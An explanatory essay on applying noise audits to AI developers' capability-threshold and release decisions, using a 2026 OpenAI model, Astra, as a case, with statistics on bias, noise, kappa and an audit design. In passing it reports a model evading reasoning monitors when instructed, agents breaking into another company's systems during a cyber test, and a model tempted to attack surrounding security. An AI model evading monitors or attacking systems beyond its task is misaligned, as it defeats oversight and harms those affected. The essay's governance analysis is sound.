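# Noise Audits of Dangerous-Capability and Release Decisions at AI Developers

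## Release decisions, risk thresholds and what counts as noise

Before releasing a new model, companies that build the most capable AI systems test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A small group then decides whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and whether the company may release it. These decisions rest partly on test scores and partly on judgement, so a second qualified team given the same model and evidence might reach a different conclusion.

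A noise audit directly measures how much the judgements of several qualified people vary when they assess the same cases independently. No AI developer appears to have published one for its own decisions, so the available evidence is indirect. Much of it consists of disagreements between people who also differed in ways other than their judgement, and it is easy to misread without knowing how the decisions are made.

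### From test scores to a release

Most large developers have written rules based on capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which the rules call for stronger safeguards or a halt. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compares this approach with two others. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself, which is closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate either reliably for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, though the brief lists how to determine whether a model has crossed one as an open question.

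OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in August and September 2026 shows the steps in a release decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal.

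The process begins with automated tests. For each test, staff decide in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, for instance by outside experts or in a laboratory. The formal decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold is called the threshold determination. Test scores inform this decision but don't settle it, because under the framework it also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

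If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write another report on the safeguards, and the same group judges whether these reduce the risk of severe harm enough. The group sends its recommendation to the company's leadership, who can approve or reject it. A board committee oversees the leadership. The final release decision is whether to release the model generally, release it to selected users, keep it internal or hold it back.

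OpenAI gave its first public verdict on Astra on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It published a firm verdict on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but the post contains no formula for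 deriving that verdict from the results.

Assessing the safeguards required at least as much judgement. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into harmful cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, also reported that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, and that its reasoning had become less revealing than Sol's. No test score settles whether a better-behaved model that is harder to monitor is safe enough, so OpenAI's decision-makers had to use their judgement. They decided that Astra was safe enough, and OpenAI released it on 3 September.

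Two kinds of published document record such decisions. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the developer's tests and safeguards, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does. A risk report is a periodic argument about how much risk a developer's models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months, separately from releases. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on its weak points. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment. The board and a separate trust learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already impose.

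A wrong verdict does harm in either direction. If the assessors miss a threshold crossing, the company may release a model without the safeguards that its own rules demand. Those rules address very large harms. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as at least thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the assessors see a crossing where there is none, the company needlessly delays a useful product and burdens its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows how much a verdict can disrupt development. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI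 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of development over safety. The Astra verdict was not the only reason for these measures, since OpenAI was also reacting to an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

Users also bear some of the burden. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That argument is convenient for a company that doesn't want to pause, but that doesn't make it wrong. Still, the possible harms of missing that a model has crossed a threshold far outweigh a few weeks' delay, which is a reason to set thresholds cautiously. Cautious thresholds work only if different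 assessors apply them the same way.

### Noise and bias

A hypothetical case illustrates the two kinds of error. Suppose a model crosses a company's threshold if at least 35 out of 100 beginners could complete a hazardous laboratory task with its help. Before anyone tests this in a trial, five assessors read the same file and independently estimate the number as 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Two of them would declare the threshold crossed and three would not. Someone then runs the trial, and 40 beginners succeed.

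The five estimates average 30, which is 10 too low. This average error in one direction is called bias. The estimates also vary widely, although all five people answered the same question from the same file. Unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, which should be the same, is called noise. The table compares this panel with two hypothetical panels reading the same file.

| Panel | Five estimates | Average | Bias | Say "crossed" |
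|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased and noisy | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | −10 | 2 of 5 |
| Biased, hardly noisy | 28, 29, 30, 31, 32 | 30 | −10 | 0 of 5 |
| Noisy, not biased | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 0 | 3 of 5 |

A company that asks only one member of the noisy, unbiased panel gets the right verdict three times in five, depending on which member is available. The members of the panel with hardly any noise all reach the wrong verdict. Agreement among assessors therefore doesn't prove that they are right, and a developer could remove nearly all the noise from its decisions and still release dangerous models.

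Noise can be measured without knowing the true answer. The spread of the estimates was visible before the trial, whereas the bias came to light only after it. With dangerous capabilities, the true answer may never be known, because the decisive experiment would be unethical or would itself be the disaster. An audit can still measure the spread and divide it by source, for example by separating out the variation caused by some assessors being stricter than their colleagues on every case.

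### Disagreement that is not noise

People can reach different verdicts on a model for reasons other than noise, such as having seen different evidence. OpenAI's verdict on Astra changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in under four weeks, but the company had run more tests in between, so the change does not show that its assessors were inconsistent. Second-hand accounts can also make it unclear what a verdict was. On 18 August, Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, while OpenAI wrote the same day that it had preliminary evidence that Astra "may" be one.

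Outside critics usually see less than insiders do. Anthropic shares the full text of a risk report with at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version. Its policy covers cases where the redactions are too heavy for a public reader to judge meaningfully whether to agree. A critic who rejects the company's conclusion after reading the public version might have accepted it after reading the full report.

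Assessors may also be applying different written rules. Many thresholds depend on how much a model adds to what people could do without it, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found that companies choose different baselines for that comparison. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools of 2021. Anthropic used a fixed baseline of 2023 for its initial assessments, and Microsoft counted whatever was currently available, including models that anyone can download. Because a model might add a great deal to the search engines of 2021 but very little to the free models of its own year, two careful assessors could reach opposite verdicts and both be correct under their own rules.

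Rules can also differ within a single company. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, and the company notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Rules also change over time. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, so verdicts from April and June may be based on different thresholds.

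Finally, assessors may openly hold different values. Suppose two of them agree that releasing a model carries a one in 10,000 chance of severe harm. One would release it because of the good it would do and the other would not, though neither is mistaken about the model. The Frontier Model Forum treats the acceptable level of risk as a matter for public debate as well as technical analysis, and making assessors more consistent would not settle what that level should be.

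An assessor who raises an estimate of the model's ability because they dislike risk has let a preference into a factual question instead of stating it openly. If a colleague with other preferences lowers the estimate, the gap between the two is noise, because the company asked both for the same fact. Threshold determinations are mostly questions of fact, at least formally. Release decisions involve value judgments to a much greater extent, so noise in them is harder to identify.

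A disagreement is good evidence of noise only when the assessors differ but the model, the evidence, the written rule and the question are the same. This condition applies to all the evidence on the subject, from experiments with raters to public disputes over particular models. Disagreements between two companies, or between a company and its critics, rarely meet it. They may still be informative, but they aren't good evidence that the whole gap is noise.

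### Why the question is pressing at the end of 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model with Critical capabilities, and within seventeen months it had released one. Over the same period, many tests stopped distinguishing between models. Two models that both score 100% on ExploitBench may differ widely in skill, but the benchmark cannot measure the difference. The Astra system card describes similar ceilings in more ordinary safety tests. OpenAI had introduced harder sets of harmful requests because models did so well on the old ones, and it dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content.

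A ceiling is most troublesome when a developer wants to conclude that a model is still below a threshold. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that tests can establish only the least a model is capable of. Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing is weak evidence that it lacks one, because better tools, further training or better prompting might have brought the ability out. When models failed even the easy tests, a developer could still argue fairly comfortably that they were far from dangerous. Once models pass, the developer has to argue that they can do the test task but not the real one, and people can judge that argument very differently.

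Anthropic described this difficulty in February 2026, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on these assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

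By July the company's written policy had changed in the same direction. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in great detail in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This approach leaves room for evidence that nobody foresaw, but Anthropic concedes in the same passage that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

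## How a noise audit works

A company can use a noise audit to measure how much its assessors' ideas of good risk assessment differ. The standard account of the method is *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Collecting independent judgements of the same cases is easy, and most of the effort goes into making the result hard to dismiss.

### Running the audit

The organisers first choose whose judgements to study. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein look for a sizeable group of interchangeable professionals, meaning that if one were away, the organisation would give the case to another and expect a similar answer. The professionals should be able to do the task from written information and give their answer as a number, such as a price or a probability. Yes-or-no verdicts need different statistics.

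Recognised experts in the task then write the cases. These can be long, realistic files or short lists of facts, but they have to be convincing. The authors think an audit is worth running only if it is clear that people in the organisation would accept widely scattered answers as evidence that their real decisions are scattered too.

Before anyone judges a case, the organisers meet the executives to hear their objections and ask them to commit to accepting the result, whatever it is. They also ask how far apart the executives expect two randomly chosen answers to be, how much disagreement the business could tolerate, and what it would cost to be 15% too high or 15% too low. The organisers write down the replies so that nobody can misremember them once the results are in.

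The participants work at the same time, usually for half a day, in separate places and without talking to each other. Nobody tells them that the study is about consistency, since they might then coordinate their answers. The authors advise calling it a decision-making study and avoiding the word "noise". Participants need to know that nobody in the organisation will see their individual answers. After the last case, they fill in a questionnaire about the facts that mattered most to them, which helps the analysts work out why some answers were extreme.

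### The insurance company

The best-known noise audit took place at a large insurance company. Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, dates it to 2015. Executives at the company wrote four cases for underwriters, who set the price of insuring a risk, and six for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. According to *Noise*, 48 underwriters made 86 judgements and 68 adjusters made 113, so about 20 people judged each case.

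*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), a magazine article with the same title as the later book, describes how to turn such answers into a noise index. The index is the difference between two people's answers as a percentage of their average. If one person values a case at $600 and another at $1,000, the difference is $400, the average is $800 and the index is 50%. The analysts calculate this for every pair of people who judged the case and then average the results.

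The insurance executives had expected a difference of about 10%. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. If two quotes average $100,000, a 10% difference puts them at $95,000 and $105,000, while a 55% difference puts them at $72,500 and $127,500.

The 2016 article reports averages of 60% and 48% for two groups at unnamed financial firms. These are probably the same audits, reported with means instead of medians, since the numbers of cases and people match closely. Experience made little difference, with averages of 62% and 46% among people with at least five years in the job.

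When Kahneman and colleagues asked 828 other executives from a variety of industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was again 10%. The researchers' explanation for this optimism is that experienced professionals trust their own judgement and respect their colleagues, so they assume that their colleagues would agree with them. If that is right, an AI company's confidence that its assessors would agree is weak evidence that they would.

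The insurance audit's one serious limitation was that participants judged fewer than two cases each on average. This was enough to measure the overall spread of their judgments but not to learn much about its causes.

### Measuring noise without the right answer

Nobody needed to know the correct price of the insurance policies to carry out the audit, because noise can be calculated from the answers alone. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each answer and the average answer. A person's error is their answer minus the true value, which is the same for everyone, so changing the true value would shift all the errors by the same amount and leave the distances between them unchanged.

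It does matter for total error, which statisticians commonly measure by squaring each person's error and averaging the squares. This mean squared error has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The equation holds because, for any set of numbers, the average of the squares minus the square of the average equals the square of the standard deviation. When the numbers are errors, their average is the bias and their standard deviation is the noise.

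In the example of three hypothetical panels estimating how many of 100 beginners could complete a hazardous laboratory task, the true number was 40. The first panel's estimates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 were off by −30, −20, −10, 0 and 10. The squares of these errors average 300, of which 100 comes from bias and 200 from noise.

| Panel | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased and noisy | 100 | 200 | 300 |
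| Biased, hardly noisy | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| Noisy, not biased | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Bias and noise count equally in the equation, so reducing noise by a given amount improves accuracy just as much in a biased organisation as in an unbiased one. But in the panel with the smallest squared error, all five members wrongly said the model had not crossed the threshold. Squared error depends on how far an estimate is from the truth, whereas a threshold verdict depends only on which side of the line the estimate falls. The equation therefore suits prices and prison terms better than release decisions.

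With several cases, the equation needs another term. A group might overestimate every biological risk and underestimate every cyber risk, and have an average bias of zero despite being wrong each time. A noise audit would not detect these errors if all the group's members made the same ones.

### Level noise and pattern noise

An audit can find out where noise comes from only if the same people judge several cases. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, did this with US federal judges. They interviewed 264 judges for about ninety minutes each in late 1979 and analysed the sentences of 208. Each judge sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders on the basis of seven facts, including the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and any criminal record. The resulting 3,328 prison terms, which averaged seven years, form a grid with a row for each judge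 and a column for each case.

Sentences should vary between columns because some crimes deserve longer ones. Variation within a column is noise, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the total across an organisation system noise. Part of it is level noise, which arises because some judges are stricter on average than others. The rest is pattern noise, which arises because judges differ in which cases they treat more strictly.

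One cell of the grid illustrates the difference. The average sentence in Case C was 3.7 years. Judge 3's sentences averaged 5.0 years across all the cases, two years below the overall mean, so if judges differed only in general strictness, Judge 3 would have given 1.7 years. The actual sentence was 4 years. The extra 2.3 years is a pattern error, since this lenient judge was unusually hard on this offender. Over the whole grid, the two kinds of noise combine in the same way as bias and noise:

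system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In the book's calculation, system noise was 3.4 years and level noise was 2.4 years. Their squares are about 11.6 and 5.8, and the difference is 5.8, so pattern noise was also about 2.4 years. If the sentences follow a bell curve, the average gap between the sentences of two randomly chosen judges is 1.128 times the system noise, or 3.8 years.

These figures are probably too low. The original paper attributed 45% of the variation in prison terms to the cases, 21% to the judges and 34% to interactions. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein assumed that about a third of the interactions involved only the facts of a case, such as role and plea, and not the judges. They added that third to the cases' share, raising it to 56%, and equated this share with the variance of the 16 average sentences, which is 15. But the original 45% already corresponds to that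 variance, since the paper's sum of squares for the cases, 49,735, divided by 3,328 sentences is 14.9. Any effect of combining facts is therefore already in the 45%, and the whole 34% should count as pattern noise.

| | *Noise* | Recalculated from Clancy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Pattern noise | 2.4 years | 3.4 years |
| System noise | 3.4 years | 4.3 years |
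| Average gap between two judges | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The correction makes pattern noise the larger component, which fits the results of an earlier experiment. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent 20 edited files from real cases to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In 16 of the cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. Sentences in an extortion case ranged from three to twenty years.

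Hardly any of these judges were consistently harsh or lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked them by severity in 13 of the cases and found that 29 of the 50 had an average rank near the middle. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another.

An organisation can correct for level noise fairly easily once it knows who is strict, but pattern noise is harder to correct. The largest source of pattern noise that Clancy and colleagues could identify was disagreement about how serious robbery is compared with fraud. Assessors at an AI company might similarly disagree about how serious biology risks are compared with cybersecurity risks, and a colleague with a reputation for caution might be cautious about only one of them.

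These were exercises on paper, and it isn't obvious whether judges would disagree more or less in court. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein suspect they would disagree more, because real cases contain more information to disagree about. Partridge and Eldridge worried that the exercise might exaggerate disagreement, because judges may take less care when nobody actually goes to prison. They found a similar spread among experienced judges sentencing familiar offences, and concluded that their results were a reasonable approximation of real sentencing. Clancy and colleagues were more cautious and treated their figures only as indicators. The same doubt would apply to any audit in which AI assessors judged files with no release at stake.

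### Occasion noise

The same person may also judge the same case differently at different times or when irrelevant circumstances change, which is called occasion noise. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two days, and their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists twice rated the severity of the same biopsy results, the correlation between their ratings was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the idea to cancer radiotherapy, lists fatigue and time pressure as causes. Both could plausibly arise at an AI company trying to reach a verdict within days.

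The sentencing study could not measure it, because each judge saw each case only once. Judge 3's extra 2.3 years in Case C might reflect a settled view of that kind of crime or just a bad morning. In a grid with one answer per cell, these look exactly the same, so the book treats occasion noise as part of pattern noise:

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Separating assessors' settled views from occasion noise requires each assessor to judge the same file twice. If nothing relevant has changed in between, the settled views cancel out in the difference between the two answers, leaving only occasion noise. Since both answers contain occasion noise, the average squared difference is twice the square of the occasion noise. For example, if every assessor's second estimate differed from the first by 10 beginners, the average squared difference would be 100, and occasion noise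 would be the square root of half that, or about 7 beginners.

The division is imperfect. A judge in a bad mood for the whole ninety minutes may be harsh in all 16 cases, and this will be counted as level noise. The organisers would have to repeat the session on another day to detect the effect of mood.

Repeating cases is awkward because people recognise them and give the same answer again, partly to save effort and partly to stay consistent. *Noise* cites a review of 41 studies of how consistently professionals repeat their own judgments, none of which set out to measure occasion noise. The file on a well-known AI model would be especially hard to disguise.

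### When disagreement is legitimate

According to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, diversity of opinion is often valuable, but courts and insurers are supposed to decide consistently. Kahneman therefore partly agrees with the many professionals who would object that disagreement between experts is healthy, and that an organisation where everyone agrees has probably stopped thinking.

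The same is true when a company applies its own written threshold to a model. The company benefits from having people who read the evidence differently if they argue about it before the decision, but it gains nothing from a verdict that depends on which of them was available that week.

A more sophisticated version of the objection is that each expert may be following a coherent approach of their own. Partridge and Eldridge thought this quite possible. Their results were compatible with every judge having a rational and consistent explanation for all of their sentences, but there would have been several different explanations among the judges. The judges would then not have been careless, but a defendant's sentence would still depend on which judge took the case.

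Part of the objection still holds, because an audit shows that people disagree but not who is right. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein measure a judge's "error" from the average sentence, and they acknowledge that this error may correct an injustice if the average judge is wrong. In the biased and noisy panel, the two assessors with the highest estimates were the only ones to say correctly that the model had crossed the threshold. If the company had trained them to agree with their colleagues, it would have reduced its noise and lost its only correct verdicts. A wide spread is therefore a reason to find out why people differ before trying to make them agree.

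### Decisions that happen only once

An insurer prices risks all the time, so it makes sense to ask how consistent its prices are. An AI company decides only once whether to release a particular frontier model, usually with new tests and under new circumstances. It may seem meaningless to call that decision noisy, because a single verdict has no spread.

A decision made only once can still be noisy, because noise is a property of the process that produces verdicts. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe the judgement someone makes as one picked from a "cloud of possibilities", most of which nobody ever sees. When OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, different staff might have written the report, another member of the advisory group might have spoken first, or the group might have met on a different day. If changes like these could have reversed the verdict on the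 same evidence, the process was noisy.

The claim has substance because a company can observe some of the other possibilities by asking several qualified people to judge the file separately before they discuss it. Each column of the sentencing grid is a small noise audit, so even a unique case is enough to measure the total spread. Separating level noise from pattern noise takes more than one case, because nobody can tell from a single case whether an assessor is strict in general or only about this model.

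Releases also have more in common than they appear to. The models change, but a company may apply the same written thresholds to several of them, using similar kinds of reports. The company could ask the same assessors to judge files on several past models, although the assessors might remember the original verdicts.

Rare decisions are likely to be noisier than routine ones. Kahneman and colleagues point out that expert chess players largely agree about a position, and drivers largely agree about who has priority at a junction, because they have practised for years with quick and clear feedback. Without such feedback, people become more confident with experience but not necessarily more consistent. Assessors of dangerous AI capabilities see few cases and may never learn whether they were right. The expectation that their decisions are noisier is an inference from other professions, and only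 an audit could show whether it holds for these assessors.

The small number of assessors is a more serious obstacle than the uniqueness of the decision. If answers follow a bell curve, a standard deviation measured from five people will typically be off by about a third, compared with about a tenth for 50 people. The members of a safety committee are also not really interchangeable, because they may have different expertise and they reach their verdict together. A company could get a larger sample by including other qualified staff or outside experts, but those people may disagree with one another more or less than the committee members do.

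## Auditing a yes-or-no threshold decision

Judges and underwriters answer with numbers, so the standard deviation of their answers measures their noise directly. A threshold determination has only two answers, "crossed" and "not crossed", so two assessors can reach the same verdict from very different estimates or opposite verdicts from nearly identical ones. An audit of threshold determinations therefore needs carefully chosen cases and different statistics.

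### Distance from the threshold

The hypothetical laboratory task had a threshold of 35 out of 100 beginners. The biased and noisy panel's estimates averaged 30 with a standard deviation of about 14, so the average was roughly a third of a standard deviation below the threshold. If a much larger group's estimates formed a bell curve with the same average and spread, about 37% of its members would say "crossed".

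Two randomly chosen members disagree if one says "crossed" and the other doesn't. If p is the share of the group who say "crossed", then:

chance that two assessors disagree = 2 × p × (1 − p)

When each assessor has a 37% chance of saying "crossed", two assessors disagree about 47% of the time, nearly as often as if each had tossed a coin. Two standard deviations below the threshold, only 2.3% of assessors say "crossed" and 4.4% of pairs disagree. The figures are the same at the same distance above the threshold, with the verdicts reversed.

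| Average estimate's distance below the threshold | Say "crossed" | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 50% |
| One third | 37% | 47% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A split verdict on one model is weak evidence of how large the noise is. If the average estimate is exactly at the threshold, half of all pairs of assessors disagree, even when their estimates are very close together. Far from the threshold, even very noisy assessors agree. An audit that used only harmless models and obviously dangerous ones would find almost perfect agreement and reveal little about the difficult decisions. The organisers need cases near the threshold, and numerical estimates as well as verdicts.

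Fingerprint examiners show the same pattern. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) found that examiners agreed very well on some pairs of prints and very badly on others. They attributed much of the variation to borderline cases in which examiners had to choose a category. Most disagreements were about whether the prints contained enough information to reach any conclusion. An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides between "not crossed" and "we cannot rule it out".

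An audit of mostly borderline cases will exaggerate how often assessors disagree about an ordinary model, so a developer should report the results for borderline and clear cases separately. Borderline models may be rare, but unless a company's models improve in very large jumps, one will come close to the threshold before a later one clearly passes it, and that is when the company most needs a reliable verdict.

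### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two assessors give the same verdict. It can be very misleading when one verdict is rare. Suppose two assessors judge 100 cases, both clear the same 90, and each flags a different 5 as having crossed the threshold. Their agreement is 90%, even though they disagree on every case that either of them flagged.

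| | B says "not crossed" | B says "crossed" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "not crossed" | 90 | 5 |
| A says "crossed" | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the cases, but they have never agreed that a model was dangerous. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two assessors would reach by chance if each flagged the same number of cases at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

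Each assessor clears 95% of the cases and flags 5%. By chance, both would clear 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and both would flag 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, slightly more than the assessors' actual agreement of 90%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. When each assessor flags only five of 100 cases, this is the lowest possible kappa. It is close to 0 even though the assessors disagreed about every model that either of them flagged as dangerous.

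*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. For the left eyes, they agreed on 88% of the dogs, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the verdicts were "yes". When the researchers changed the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common but agreement was still 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. Two companies' kappas are therefore hard to compare if only one of them audits mostly safe models.

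Kowalska and colleagues recommend also reporting agreement on each verdict separately. Agreement on "crossed" is twice the number of cases that both assessors flagged, divided by the two assessors' combined number of flags. In the example of 100 cases, agreement is 0 out of 10 (0%) on "crossed" and 180 out of 190 (95%) on "not crossed". These two percentages show the problem more clearly than kappa does.

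Cohen's kappa works for only two assessors. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, and analysts can use it for yes-or-no verdicts, ranked options or numbers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is also about −0.05 in the example. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes alpha and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, as the most flexible measures for verdicts of this kind. Alpha suits an audit better because it can handle missing answers, which are likely if some assessors have to skip a file about a model they worked on.

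If the assessors give numbers, analysts can use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in the answers that comes from real differences between the cases:

intraclass correlation = case variance / (case variance + system noise²)

The version of the intraclass correlation used here applies when the same assessors judge every case, they represent a larger pool of possible assessors, and their absolute answers matter as well as their rankings. In the 1981 study of federal judges, differences between cases accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms, so the intraclass correlation was about 0.45.

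The intraclass correlation has a drawback for threshold audits because it depends on how varied the cases are. Suppose the square of the noise is 200, as in the biased and noisy panel. If the cases have a variance of 800, the intraclass correlation is 0.8. If the organisers choose only borderline cases, with a variance of 50, it falls to 0.2, although the assessors are as consistent as before. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of panels and committees, lists the same effect in peer review, where agreement between reviewers can fall after an earlier stage has removed the weakest applications. An audit should therefore report the standard deviation in its original units as its main result, with the intraclass correlation as a supplement.

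### The missing study

As of early December 2026, no AI developer, government body or outside assessor appears to have published a noise audit of threshold determinations or release decisions. Outsiders do review companies' conclusions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for example, describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). The reviewers found important gaps in it. But this was a single review, and the reviewers had already read DeepMind's conclusion, so it can't show how much independent verdicts would have varied. The same is true of what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmatory assessments, in which a third party checks how a developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

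The closest precedent comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes this experiment as a type of noise audit. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.34). In the organisers' survey, 48% of responses called the paper borderline.

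It isn't clear why no developer has done the same. Perhaps nobody at these companies has the job of commissioning such a study. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' written rules and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal auditors. A company may also not want a written record that its assessors were evenly split on a model it later released.

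### A design for a developer

A developer could run a useful audit with 20 assessors, 12 case files and one kind of risk, such as cybersecurity. Twelve of the assessors might come from inside the company and eight from outside. Each would judge all 12 files and judge four of them again some weeks later. If each reading takes 90 minutes, each assessor would need 24 hours, or about three working days. The half-day session that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend would be too short for evidence this complicated.

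The organisers would compile the files from the company's internal reports on past models, including intermediate versions that it never released. Each file needs the exact wording of the threshold, the test results, an account of how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and any expert reports. Editors would remove the verdict and anything that reveals it. At OpenAI, for instance, staff write a safeguards report only if the model has crossed the threshold, so including one would tell assessors the verdict. Every file should therefore contain a safeguards section, which the assessors open only after they have answered the question about capability.

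Public documents would make poor case files. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked companies' reports against a list of details that readers need to interpret a test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. Assessors would have to guess the missing details, and some of their disagreement would come from guessing differently. The audit would then overstate the noise in decisions that insiders make with the full evidence.

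A few people who will not take part in the audit should read the draft files first and estimate how close each model is to the threshold. The organisers could use these estimates to choose about eight borderline files, plus two clearly below the threshold and two clearly above it. The clear-cut files show whether the assessors have understood the rule. If several assessors judge an obviously dangerous model to be below the threshold, the wording of the threshold or the file itself may be at fault.

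The assessors would answer separate questions about capability, safeguards and release. For capability, they would give the probability that the model meets the threshold as written, and then a verdict. Both answers are necessary because two people can agree on the probability and still reach different verdicts. If both think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, one may clear it because it probably hasn't, and the other may flag it because nobody can rule it out. They disagree only about how much proof the rule requires. Ulery and colleagues mention statistical models of this situation, in which each examiner has an unobserved personal cut-off. With both answers, the organisers could estimate each assessor's cut-off and find out whether the company needs better evidence or a clearer rule.

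Before the question on safeguards, all the assessors should be told to assume that the model has crossed the threshold. They would then estimate the probability that someone could get past the safeguards and cause severe harm within a year. Without the shared assumption, their disagreements about capability would carry over into these estimates.

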